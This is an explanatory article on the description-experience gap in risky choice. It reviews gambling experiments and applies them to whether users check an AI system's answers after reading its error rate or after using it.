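# The Description-Experience Gap and How People Learn an AI System's Reliability

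## What is the description-experience gap, and how does it apply to judging an AI's reliability?

The description-experience gap is a pattern psychologists have found in risky choice. People who read the odds of an unlikely outcome tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it by trying things and seeing what happens tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Most of the evidence comes from small monetary gambles, but people can also learn an AI system's reliability in these two ways, by reading how often it makes mistakes or by using it.

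Suppose two people use an AI system that gets 5% of its answers wrong. One has read that figure but has hardly used the system. The other has never seen the figure but has asked the system twenty questions and noticed no mistakes. This is not unusual, since about 36% of people would get twenty correct answers in a row at that error rate. When each gets a new answer, the answer is as likely to be wrong for one as for the other, but the gambling experiments suggest that the user who read the figure is more likely to check it.

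### Description and experience

Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018), in *Experience and description*, define description as a full or partial summary, in symbols, of a situation, which the decision maker gets from someone else. An error rate or a warning is a description. Experience is what a person learns by dealing with the situation directly and seeing its outcomes one at a time. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give reading up on a medicine's side effects as an example of description and beta testing software as an example of experience. Both papers treat description and experience as ends of a continuum, and most people who use AI have some of each.

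Description and experience each have a weakness. Whoever writes a description decides what to count and what to leave out. Experience has no author and feels more certain, but Hertwig and colleagues point out that people find it hard to learn from events that did not happen. For example, a user who has seen twenty good answers and no bad ones has no error to remember.

Researchers who study the gap conventionally define a rare event as an outcome with a probability of 20% or less, so an error that occurs 5% of the time counts as rare. People overweight a rare event when they choose as if it were more likely than it is, and underweight it when they choose as if it were less likely. Both terms describe choices rather than beliefs, so someone can believe the chance of an error is 5% and still underweight it by choosing as if it were 1%.

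### Three ways to give people experience in a laboratory

To study description, researchers show people two gambles with every outcome and probability written out, and ask them to pick one. To study experience, they show people two buttons on a screen, each of which pays out according to odds that the participant does not know at the start. Hertwig and Erev (2009) call this a "computerized money machine" in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*. The setup has three versions.

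In the sampling version, participants press the buttons as often as they like, free of charge, and then make one choice that counts. People do much the same when they try a chatbot on questions they can already answer before deciding whether to use it at work.

With partial feedback, every press counts towards the participant's earnings, and the participant sees only what the chosen button paid. To learn about the other button, they have to press it and give up whatever their preferred button would have paid.

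With full feedback, every button press affects the participant's earnings, and the participant also sees what the other button would have paid. A user who checks every AI answer is in roughly this position, because checking also shows what would have happened if they had used the answer unchecked.

Hertwig and Erev report the gap in all three versions, though its size varies and researchers still argue about its causes.

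Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), ran an experiment that shows how feedback affects the same people's choices. They asked 125 students at two Israeli universities to choose between losing 1 shekel for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is 1 shekel either way. Each student made the choice 25 times. For the first five choices, they had only the written odds. After the sixth choice and each later one, they saw the outcomes of both options, and they could still consult the odds. At the end, the researchers picked one trial at random from the whole experiment and paid out its result in real money.

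Before feedback, the students chose the sure loss 52% of the time. Over the next five trials, with feedback, they took the risk 63% of the time, and between 62% and 64% of the time from then until the end. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, a later review by Erev, gives slightly different figures for the same experiment: 51% safe choices at first, and 65% risky choices after five trials with feedback. A separate group of 29 students, who saw results from the start, took the risk 71% of the time over the first five trials.

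This is better evidence about feedback than about description. A share of 52% is close to an even split, and Erev and colleagues find no sign of overweighting in this problem before feedback began. Overweighting is easier to see when the event is much rarer. Erev cites a 1979 problem in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options again have the same average loss, and only about one person in five took the risk. However, that choice was hypothetical, while the Israeli students played for money.

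### From gambles to unchecked answers

Accepting an AI's answer unchecked is like choosing the risky option, because it usually does no harm but occasionally does a lot. Checking is more like accepting the sure loss. It takes a little effort every time and makes the user nearly safe, though not completely, since a check can miss a mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that checking an answer takes 1 minute, an uncaught error wastes 40 minutes, and the system is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose too that a check always finds the error and that fixing it takes no time. A user who never checks loses an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 minutes per use, while a user who always checks loses 1 minute. Checking saves time overall if the error rate is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, but below that rate the user loses less time by accepting the answer unchecked.

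Skipping the check is a mistake in this example, whereas neither option was better on average in the students' 1-in-20 gamble. This difference affects how much the gamble can predict about checking. Erev and colleagues gave the same students another problem, in which the safe option paid 19 for certain and the risky one paid 20 with a probability of 90% and lost 20 otherwise. Compared with the safe option, the risky one usually pays 1 more but occasionally pays 39 less. The stakes are the same as in the checking example, but the chance of a loss is twice as high.

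| Choice | Usual gain from taking the risk | Occasional loss | Chance of the loss | Average result of taking the risk | Share taking it before feedback | Share taking it with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20 gamble | 1 shekel | 19 shekels | 5% | 0 | 48% | 62–64% |
| 1-in-10 gamble | 1 shekel | 39 shekels | 10% | −3 shekels | 13% | 20–22% |
| Skipping the check | 1 minute | 39 minutes | 5% | −1 minute | no data | no data |

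*Gains and losses are relative to the safe option.*

Feedback made the students choose the risky option more often in both gambles. In the 1-in-10 gamble, they still chose the safe option, which was clearly better, about four times in five. The checking example falls between the two gambles. A fair guess is that experience would make users check less than they should, but we can't tell from the gambles whether most users would stop checking.

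There are other reasons to be careful when applying these experiments to AI. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists features of everyday decisions that the standard experiments leave out, including delayed feedback, non-numerical outcomes, and information from several sources at once. All three apply to AI. The students saw each loss on the screen immediately, but a user who accepts a wrong answer may find out weeks later, or never, and may meanwhile hear from colleagues that the system is excellent or useless. The students' odds also stayed fixed, while an AI system's error rate depends on the question and can change with the next version.

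The gambling experiments also record only people's choices, so they bear on reliance much more directly than on trust. In research on AI, trust is a user's reported confidence in a system, and reliance is acting on its output, whether by agreeing with it, delegating to the system or not checking its answers. The two can differ, as when a user rates a system only moderately trustworthy in a survey but accepts every answer it produces. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the system's actual reliability.

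### What users of current AI can read about its errors

The description most users see is a general disclaimer near the chat window saying that the system can make mistakes. It gives no probability, so the user faces what Wulff and colleagues call a choice under uncertainty or ambiguity. Erev and colleagues also tested such choices, asking students to pick either a known or an unknown chance of winning. Before feedback, students picked the unknown chance 82% of the time when the known chance was 10%, but only 15% of the time when it was 90%. They seem to have assumed that an unknown probability lies nearer the middle. A chatbot's user has more information than these students did and is unlikely to assume that half the answers are wrong, but still has to estimate the error rate because the disclaimer doesn't give one.

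Published test results do contain numbers, which are easy to misread. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm, which tests AI models independently, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. A reader could easily conclude that the model gets 59% of its answers wrong. But the firm's definition, on the page for its factual-knowledge test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves correct answers out of the calculation:

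hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

So the rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it answered those wrongly instead of partially or not at all.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than its ordinary error rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the test's questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals, so the model must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. It answered the other 10% or so in part or declined to answer them. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%, roughly three times its error rate across all questions. Even the 22% is a poor guide to everyday use,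 because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for current models.

Other publishers use the same label for very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) traced the changes to OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate in the post was 4.2% at first and 2% about three hours later. Hertwig and colleagues give an older example of the same difficulty. A Colgate slogan claimed that 80% of dentists recommended the brand, without mentioning that the dentists could recommend several brands.

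These differences affect what a user like the one in the checking example should do, because the break-even point for checking is a 2.5% chance of a wrong answer. A user who took the chance to be 2% would be right to stop checking, while one who took it to be 4.2% should check. A user who took it to be 59% would check everything and might well give up on the system. None of this involves overweighting. The user who acts on the 59% figure has misunderstood it, and 59% is far outside the range of rare events that the gambling research covers.

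### The question for AI

It remains to be answered whether experience with an AI system changes reliance more than stated limitations do, and in which direction each misleads people. The gambles suggest that people who go by a stated error rate will be too cautious and that people who go by experience will not be cautious enough. How much harm either does depends on the error rate. At 5%, checking is the right choice, so a reader who overestimates the rate loses nothing, while a user who ignores errors loses an extra minute per use on average. At 1%, accepting every answer is better, because a user who does so loses only 0.4 minutes per use on average. A reader who treats the 1% as 3% spends a minute on each check and wastes 0.6 of it.

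Researchers have run experiments with automated aids and with AI that give people both stated accuracy and feedback. Such experiments can test which of the two has more effect on how much people rely on a system, but the results can have several explanations. If people who have used a system check it less than people who have read about it, the cause may be the way they weight a rare event. The readers may also have misunderstood the accuracy figure, or the users may have missed some of the errors.

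## How large is the gap, and how much of it comes from small samples?

People who have used an AI system may check it less than people who have read its error rate, simply because they have not yet seen it make a mistake. If that were the whole explanation, the difference would disappear once users had seen enough answers. Since 2004, when an experiment with 100 students found a very large gap, psychologists have argued about how much of it comes from small samples.

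### The 2004 experiment

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half did the sampling version of the two-button task, with unlimited free presses. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. Each point was worth 2 cents.

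| Problem | Option with the higher average | Option with the lower average | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose the higher average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
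| 5 | 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

*Amounts are in points. Each gamble pays or costs nothing otherwise.*

In Problem 1, the gamble averages 3.2 points, slightly more than the sure 3, but gives nothing one time in five. Of the students who read these odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if people give rare events less weight when they learn from experience than when they read a description, although the difference in Problem 2 was small enough to be due to chance.

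Problem 3 most closely resembles accepting an AI's answer unchecked. The gamble has a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise loses nothing, which makes it slightly worse on average than the sure loss of 3. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Twelve of the 25 samplers saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

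Most students sampled very little, with a median of 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button. In Problem 5, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the gamble yield its 32 points, so they had no reason to think it could yield anything.

The 36-point gap is probably too large to be a general estimate. The groups were small, and as Wulff and colleagues point out, the researchers had selected problems in which giving rare events less weight would change people's choices.

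### The gap is largest when one option is safe

The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues gives a better idea of the gap's usual size. It pooled 80 original datasets, nearly all from published experiments that used the sampling version. In these, 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience, and 2,208 people made about 31,000 choices from description.

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people choose as if they underweight the rarest outcome, and 13.4 points when measured by how often they choose what prospect theory predicts. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, assumes that people overweight small stated probabilities. The two measures' predictions agree in only about two-thirds of cases, so it is reassuring that both show a gap.

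These averages combine two kinds of choice with very different gaps. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points by either measure. When both options were risky, it was 2.1 points by the count of underweighting and 7.5 by the prospect theory measure. Only 28% of the pooled choices included a safe option, compared with four of the six problems in the 2004 experiment, which helps explain why the meta-analysis found a much smaller gap.

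The gap was also larger for rare outcomes. In choices with a safe option, it was 23.5 points for outcomes with a probability below about 15% and 17.1 points for more likely ones. Most AI errors that users have to worry about are probably in the rarer group.

People who use AI at work don't usually get to test it without consequences, because a wrong answer can harm them from the first day. Their situation is closer to experiments with partial feedback, where every button press affects the payoff. In a smaller analysis of seven articles on such experiments, Wulff and colleagues again found a gap of 20 to 23 points in choices with a safe option.

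One likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of choice is that two risky options can each contain a rare event. If people underweight both events, the effects may cancel out. A sure thing contains no rare event, so nothing offsets the underweighting of the rare event in the risky option.

This suggests that the gap should affect some decisions about AI more than others. In the earlier example, a system is wrong 5% of the time and checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 2.5%. A user who acts as if errors were half as likely as they are is right at that threshold, and any further underweighting would make them stop checking. But suppose the same user has to choose between the AI's judgment and their own, which is wrong 10% of the time. Halving both rates gives 2.5% and 5%, so the user would still correctly prefer the AI.

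So the gap should affect people's decisions about whether to check or accept an AI's answer more than their choices between the AI's judgment and their own. This is an inference from research on gambles, not a finding about AI, and it depends on how similar the two decisions are to those gambles. Checking is not perfectly safe, and people who often make mistakes are not comparing two rare events in the second decision.

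### What a short run of uses can show

Sampling error is the difference between how often an outcome occurs in a person's sample and its true probability. Suppose that a system gets a share p of its answers wrong, that each answer is equally likely to be wrong whatever happened before, and that the user notices every error. The chance of seeing no error in k uses is then:

(1 − p)^k

At a 5% error rate, most people who have used the system 13 times or fewer have seen no errors. At 1%, the same is true for up to 68 uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a user needs 59 uses at the 5% rate and 299 at the 1% rate. Many people will form a habit of checking or not checking the system's output long before that.

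In the running example, about 60% of users have seen no errors after ten uses. Nearly a third have seen exactly one, which gives them an observed error rate of 10%, twice the true rate. The rest have seen two or more. Most users therefore see too few errors and a minority see too many, but the average observed rate across all users is exactly 5%, so experience is not biased in that sense.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the same lopsidedness with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare outcome has a 10% chance. The expected number of rare outcomes is two, and 285 people get exactly two. Another 392 get fewer, and 323 get more. These counts follow a binomial distribution, which is skewed when the event is rare. Nobody can see the event fewer than zero times, but some people see it five or six times, so a smaller group with high counts balances a larger one with low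 counts.

The skew is mild in this example and stronger in shorter samples. Across the six problems of the 2004 experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than expected. This is partly because seven draws with a 10% chance of the rare event produce it 0.7 times on average, so anyone who never sees it is below the expected number.

The table shows how slowly a user's record becomes informative. Its last column gives the share of users whose observed error rate is below 2.5%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile, even though the true rate is 5%.

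| Uses | Have seen no error (5% error rate) | Have seen no error (1% error rate) | Record wrongly suggests not checking (5% error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 12% |

Even after 100 uses, about one user in eight would stop checking if they relied only on their own record. These users would be responding sensibly to a sample that happened to contain too few errors, without underweighting anything they had seen.

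At a 1% error rate, small samples do less harm because accepting every answer is the better policy. After ten uses, 90% of users have seen no errors and would be right not to check. The other 10% have seen at least one error and may keep checking unnecessarily. Small samples can therefore make people too cautious as well as careless.

All of this matters more because people in the experiments stopped sampling before they had a reliable picture. Wulff and colleagues found that people made a median of 20 draws across the two options combined, and 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of trials where people chose when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome.

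Small samples may even encourage people to stop sampling, because they make the choice look easier than it is. In the typical sample, the average results of the two options differed by about 40%, whereas the true averages in the written problems differed by about 19%. People who had missed an outcome chose the option with the better observed average 89% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had seen every outcome. Whether to check an AI system's answers looks like an easy choice to a user who has never seen it make a mistake, because accepting its answers has done no harm so far and every check has taken a minute.

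### Does sampling error explain the whole gap?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error explains almost all of the gap. They pointed out that someone can appear to underweight a rare event because it turned up too rarely in their sample, or because they misjudged how often it turned up. The choices contradict prospect theory only if people judge the frequency correctly and still give the event too little weight when they choose.

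Their example is Problem 6, a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each gamble, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. For about 73 of the 100, the choice will appear to be between a gamble that gives nothing and one that sometimes gives 3 points. They will naturally choose the second gamble, and the researcher, who knows about the 32, will record this as underweighting the rare outcome.

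Fox and Hadar then reanalyzed the 2004 data. When they applied prospect theory to the true probabilities, it wrongly predicted most choices from experience. When they applied it to the frequencies each student had seen, it correctly predicted most of these choices, at about the same rate as choices from description.

They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who estimated the probabilities as well as making choices. The estimates closely followed the frequencies the students had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory's predictions matched 40% of choices when calculated from the true probabilities and 63% when calculated from the students' own estimates.

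This is good evidence that sampling error was the main cause of the 2004 result, but weaker evidence that it was the only cause, because 63% agreement leaves more than a third of the choices unexplained. Fox and Hadar thought the fit would have been better if they had measured each person's attitude to risk instead of using typical values from earlier research.

If Fox and Hadar are right that the gap comes from small samples, a user who has seen a representative set of an AI system's answers should check its answers about as often as someone who has read its error rate. Otherwise, the user may check less often, even after seeing a long and accurate record.

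Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this by eliminating sampling error. They first gave each of 121 students in the Boston area 13 choices to find two gambles that the student liked about equally. For example, one gamble offered a 10% chance of $40 and the other a 90% chance of a smaller amount that varied by student. This was meant to keep differences in students' taste for risk from affecting the result.

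The students then chose between their two gambles, with the smaller amount reduced by 2 cents. Some read the odds. The others had to draw every ball from two boxes of 100 balls, each marked with an amount of money, before choosing. They had pencil and paper, and most kept a tally. They saw each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied, yet only 38% chose the riskier gamble, compared with 56% of those who read the odds.

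This 18-point gap can't be due to sampling error. Its size is harder to interpret, because people who are nearly indifferent between two options are easy to sway, and the same influence might move far fewer people who have a clear preference. The students had also reached that indifference by reading odds, and they may not have been indifferent between the same gambles when they learned about them by drawing balls.

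Both gambles were risky, and the meta-analysis found little or no gap in such cases. But here the effects of underweighting the two rare events add up. Underweighting the 10% chance of $40 makes the riskier gamble look worse, and underweighting the 10% chance of getting nothing makes the safer one look better.

Wulff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from other data, judging small samples to be the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. In 11 comparisons where researchers had reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

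These studies mostly used problems with a safe option, for which the usual gap is about 20 points. The gap in these studies was 14.8 points, so by that comparison better samples removed only about a quarter of it. Comparing the 14.8 points with the overall average of 9.7 would wrongly suggest that removing sampling error makes the gap bigger. A quarter seems a small share for the largest cause, but the 14.8 and 20-point figures come from different sets of studies, and some of the methods reduced sampling error without removing it.

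Some studies found gaps of 4.8 and 10 points, which may be too low because of the method they used. The researchers took the frequencies that one person had seen and showed them to another person as a written description. If the first person had never seen the 32, the description offered the second person "0 for certain", and both would choose the other option. The gap disappears in these cases because the choice is trivial.

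To avoid these difficulties, Wulff and colleagues also picked out the ordinary trials in which people happened to see outcomes about as often as the true odds implied. They found 3,681, about 9% of the total. A gap remained in five of the six choice problems with enough of these trials to compare.

Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur's *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (2025) casts doubt on how much of the gap remains. It reanalyzes the same data, comparing studies by how much people sampled. The gap appeared mostly in studies where people drew fewer than 15 times from each option. With more draws it shrank or reversed, and where it reversed, people who learned from experience gave rare events more weight than people who read descriptions.

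Tiede and colleagues used all the trials in which people decided for themselves when to stop, not just the 9% with representative samples. But people who choose to sample for longer may differ from others in ways that also affect their choices, and studies with long samples may have used different problems. Barron and Ursino avoided this difficulty by making everyone draw all 200 balls, and they still found a gap. Something other than sampling error therefore seems to contribute to the gap in some settings, but nobody has established how much of the gap would remain in people with long experience.

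The part of the gap that small samples don't explain may come from how people treat odds they have read. When Wulff and colleagues fitted prospect theory to choices that included a safe option, people who learned from experience seemed to weight outcomes roughly in line with the frequencies they had observed, while people who read descriptions overweighted rare outcomes. They advise caution about this result, and earlier analyses disagree, with 12 finding that people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes and 14 finding that they overweight them. If the result holds for AI, users who had seen a representative sample of a system's work would check it about as often as they should, and people who had read that its error rate was low would check too much. The order in which people see outcomes and a mismatch between their beliefs and their choices may also contribute to the gap.

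### Comparing a familiar option with one known only from a description

Most of these experiments compare people who read about both options with people who tried both. But someone deciding whether to replace a familiar AI system with a new one has often used the familiar system and only read about the new one.

Tiede and colleagues studied this kind of choice in two experiments, one with 219 students in Germany and one online with 248 people in the United States. Each participant made 112 choices between gambles. One group read about both options, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other.

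The third group showed no gap. In the first experiment, participants chose as if they overweighted the rarest outcome 51% of the time when it belonged to the option they had read about, and 53% of the time when it belonged to the one they had sampled. In the second experiment, both figures were 53%. Participants also showed no general preference between the option they had read about and the one they had sampled.

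These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because the usual gap was also missing between people who read about both options and people who sampled both. About 90% of the problems had two risky options, and participants sampled a lot, so a large gap was unlikely. However, the researchers also fitted prospect theory to what each participant had seen. People who sampled both options weighted amounts and probabilities differently from people who read about both, but people in the mixed group treated their two options alike. A preliminary experiment with shorter samples did produce the usual gap between those who read and those who sampled, but it also found no gap within the mixed group.

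Tiede and colleagues suggest that when people have to compare a described option with an experienced one, they put both into a common form. If this carries over to AI, users comparing a system they have used with one whose published error rate they have read should not favor either just because of how they learned about it.

Small samples would still widen the gap. In a simulation of the mixed group's choices, Tiede and colleagues found a gap of 1.5 points when people drew 20 times from the experienced option and 4.9 points when they drew only five times. The effect could be larger for rare AI errors. Suppose the old and new systems are both wrong 5% of the time, and the user has tried the old one on ten questions. There is a 60% chance that the user has seen no errors, and they would then compare the new system's published error rate of 5% with an observed rate of zero for the old one.

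## How can people expect an AI to err and still act as if it will not?

Someone who has used an AI system for months may have seen enough mistakes to say, correctly, that it is wrong one time in twenty. In the earlier checking example, anyone who believes this should check every answer, but experiments with gambles suggest that many people would not. People who learn from experience often choose as if a rare event were less likely than they say it is. Some even overestimate its probability when asked, yet still underweight it in their choices.

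### Estimates and choices from the same people

In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) asked 24 students at the Technion to choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always lost 3 points. The other lost 20 points 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, so both lost 3 points on average. After each choice, the students saw the results of both buttons. From round 51 on, they also estimated the chance that the risky button would lose 20 points in the next round.

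On average, the students estimated the chance of the loss at 27%, although it had come up in only about 16% of the rounds they had seen. If the chance were 27%, the risky button would lose an average of 5.4 points and the students should have avoided it. Yet they chose it 80% of the time over the same rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students showed both biases, so the result does not come from one group that overestimated the chance and another that took risks.

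The 80% is less striking than it looks. Every student saw the same sequence of outcomes, and only five of its 15 losses came in the second half. While the students were giving estimates, the risky button lost an average of 2 points per round, so it was the better choice.

But Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern when they drew the outcomes at random. In a second experiment, 40 students made 400 choices between options with smaller differences and the same 15% chance of the rare outcome. In the second half, they estimated that chance at 22% on average but chose the risky option 81% of the time. Of the 40 students, 20 showed both biases, overestimating the chance while choosing as if it were lower than it was. In a third experiment, the rare outcome was a gain of 18 points. Students overestimated its chance too, at 21%, yet in the same rounds only 23% of their choices were for the button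 that offered it. The gap between estimates and choices therefore doesn't depend on losses being especially memorable.

Students in the first experiment also became more cautious right after a loss, even though they thought another loss was less likely. They took the risk 56% of the time right after a loss and 77% of the time otherwise, but they put the chance of another loss at 18% right after a loss and 28% otherwise. Israeli students gave similar answers about the suicide bombings of 2000 to 2002. One group recalled being more cautious the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day, while another rated a further attack as less likely.

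Part of the overestimation may come from the question itself. Erev and Marx (2023) argue in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* that mentioning a rare event makes people give it more weight. In an experiment they cite on why a car might fail to start, people put the chance of a fuel system defect at 15%, but those who had seen a list of possible fuel problems put it at 23%. A survey question about AI errors could raise estimates in the same way, while people at work may have nothing to remind them of errors. This can't explain everything, because the students in the second experiment took the risk as often as before, even after the questions made them think about the rare outcome in every round.

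### Are the estimates and choices really inconsistent?

In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) ran three similar experiments with 412 people in Australia and found the same combination of high estimates and risky choices. But they concluded that most people were acting on their beliefs, and that those beliefs were wrong in a way the averages don't show.

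Participants' estimates rose and fell depending on how long ago the last rare outcome had occurred. About 77% of participants gave estimates that fitted a pattern of this kind, even though the outcomes were random. When asked at the end how many rare outcomes there had been, participants said about 15 on average, and the true number was 18, so they had a fair idea of the overall rate. But in each round, they seem to have been trying to predict whether the next outcome would be rare.

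An invented example shows how this can produce both biases. Suppose a student facing the 15% chance of losing 20 thinks a loss is 10% likely in four rounds out of five and 95% likely in the fifth. The student takes the risk in the four rounds that seem safe and avoids it in the fifth. The average estimate is then 27%, and the student takes the risk 80% of the time. Both figures match Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, yet every choice fits the student's estimate for that round. Real estimates are less extreme, but the same thing happens whenever people expect rare events to bunch into a few predictable rounds.

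Choices followed estimates to some extent. In rounds where they gave a higher estimate, 83% of participants were less likely to take the risk. Their choices could still be inconsistent with their estimates, because someone who takes the risk less often when they estimate 40% than when they estimate 20% may still take it too often in both cases. Barron and Yechiam had similarly found that students with higher average estimates took fewer risks.

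Szollosi and colleagues also paid people for accurate estimates, in addition to paying them for their choices. The estimates moved closer to 15%, and people took the risk more often, an increase that was clear in the largest experiment. This makes sense if they had been overestimating the danger, since a lower estimate makes the risk look better. It suggests that correcting a user's overestimate of an AI's error rate could lead them to check it less.

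### Choosing from a few remembered cases

Barron and Yechiam instead proposed that estimates and choices come from separate processes. Rare events stand out in memory, which raises people's estimates of how often they occur. When people choose, however, they consult only a few past cases, which usually include no rare event. This differs from the sampling error discussed earlier because the person has seen the rare event, perhaps many times, but doesn't draw on those occasions when choosing.

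Roth, Wänke and Erev (2022), in *Click Or Skip*, applied this idea to checking. They asked 48 people, mainly students, to decide 100 times whether to check a product before accepting it. An unchecked product earned 2 points nine times out of ten and lost 11 points otherwise. Checking took away 1 point but cancelled the loss. Checking was slightly better on average, at 0.8 points against 0.7, but it helped only one time in ten. Participants had to learn this from feedback, which showed the results of both checking and not checking.

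On the first trial, 71% of people checked. By the third trial only 23% did, and the average over all 100 trials was 41%. Roth and colleagues had predicted 34% from a simple model. In the model, a person recalls a random sample of one to nine past trials, with each sample size equally likely, and chooses whichever option would have paid more on average in those trials. People checked somewhat more than the model predicted but less than they should have.

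The stakes in this experiment were low, since skipping a check lost people only a tenth of a point on average. Still, of these experiments, it most closely resembles the decision an AI user faces, and people seemed to give up checking because checking usually achieved nothing.

Advice from others may not change this habit. In *The common origin of both oversimplified and overly complex decision rules*, Bonder, Erev and colleagues (2023) gave 325 people three cues for choosing between a risky option and the status quo. Describing the cues as recommendations from three experts made people more likely to follow the majority, even when it was best to rely on just one expert. They still behaved as if they were drawing on a small sample of past experiences.

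### Do people just remember the latest outcome?

There is a simpler way to end up relying on very few cases, which is to give the most recent ones the most weight. Psychologists often model this with a running score for each option, updated after every outcome:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest outcome

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. Only the last outcome or two matter when α is close to 1, while old outcomes keep most of their influence when it is close to 0.

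In the checking example, suppose a user starts with a score of zero for skipping the check and then loses 40 minutes to an error. If α is 0.9, the score becomes a loss of 36 minutes, which shrinks to 3.6 minutes after one correct answer and 0.36 after two. Checking takes 1 minute, so the user checks the next two answers and then stops. If α is 0.1, the user checks the next 14. In both cases, the mistake's effect is greatest immediately and then fades.

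In *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, Spektor and Wulff (2021) estimated a learning rate for each of 246 people who had chosen repeatedly among three options. One option carried a 3% chance of losing 20 points, which the researchers called an accident, and another carried a 6% chance. About 64% of people had learning rates of 0.15 or less, and 32%, whom the researchers called myopic, had rates of 0.85 or more. Myopic people turned to the safe option right after an accident, but the effect was gone one choice later. In the versions where the researchers taxed the 3% option, myopic people had 3.1 accidents on average, compared with 1.8 for people with low rates.

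If this is right, a large part of the underweighting comes from a minority who react to a bad outcome and almost immediately forget it. But Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* and disagreed. They compared the running-score model with one in which people draw a random sample of past trials. They fitted each model to a person's choices in some conditions, then used it to predict that person's choices in another. The sampling model predicted better for 64% of people and the running-score model for 34%.

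The running-score model also overstated how strongly people reacted to the latest result. In most conditions, people were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just given the best result. In the fitted model, the typical difference was 41 points. People also often repeated their previous choice, about 80% of the time in the conditions that Erev and colleagues examined most closely. In their simulations, such repetition distorted the running-score model's estimates much more than the sampling model's.

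People differed greatly in both analyses, so an average checking rate could hide the fact that some users check nearly everything and others hardly check at all. The claim that about a third of people are extremely short-sighted has weaker support, because it depends on a model that predicted most people's choices less well than the competing model did.

### The wave after a rare loss

The strongest evidence against simple recency is how people choose in the 15 or so rounds after a rare loss. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) predicted that the effect of a rare event would rise and fall instead of fading steadily, and found this pattern in published data. Erev and Marx illustrate it with data from 128 people, who chose 100 times between getting nothing for certain and taking a gamble. In one version,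 the gamble had a 10% chance of losing 10 points and otherwise gained 1.

To isolate the effect of a loss, the researchers compare how often people avoid the gamble a given number of rounds after it produced a loss with how often they avoid it the same number of rounds after a gain. Avoidance falls to its lowest point three rounds after a loss, when people are more willing to gamble than they are three rounds after a gain. It then climbs, and is highest 11 to 16 rounds after the loss. Recency alone would make avoidance highest in the first round after a loss, followed by a decline towards its usual level.

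A memory that fades steadily cannot produce this pattern. At any learning rate, a loss from 14 rounds ago should matter less than one from three rounds ago, and neither should make the gamble more attractive.

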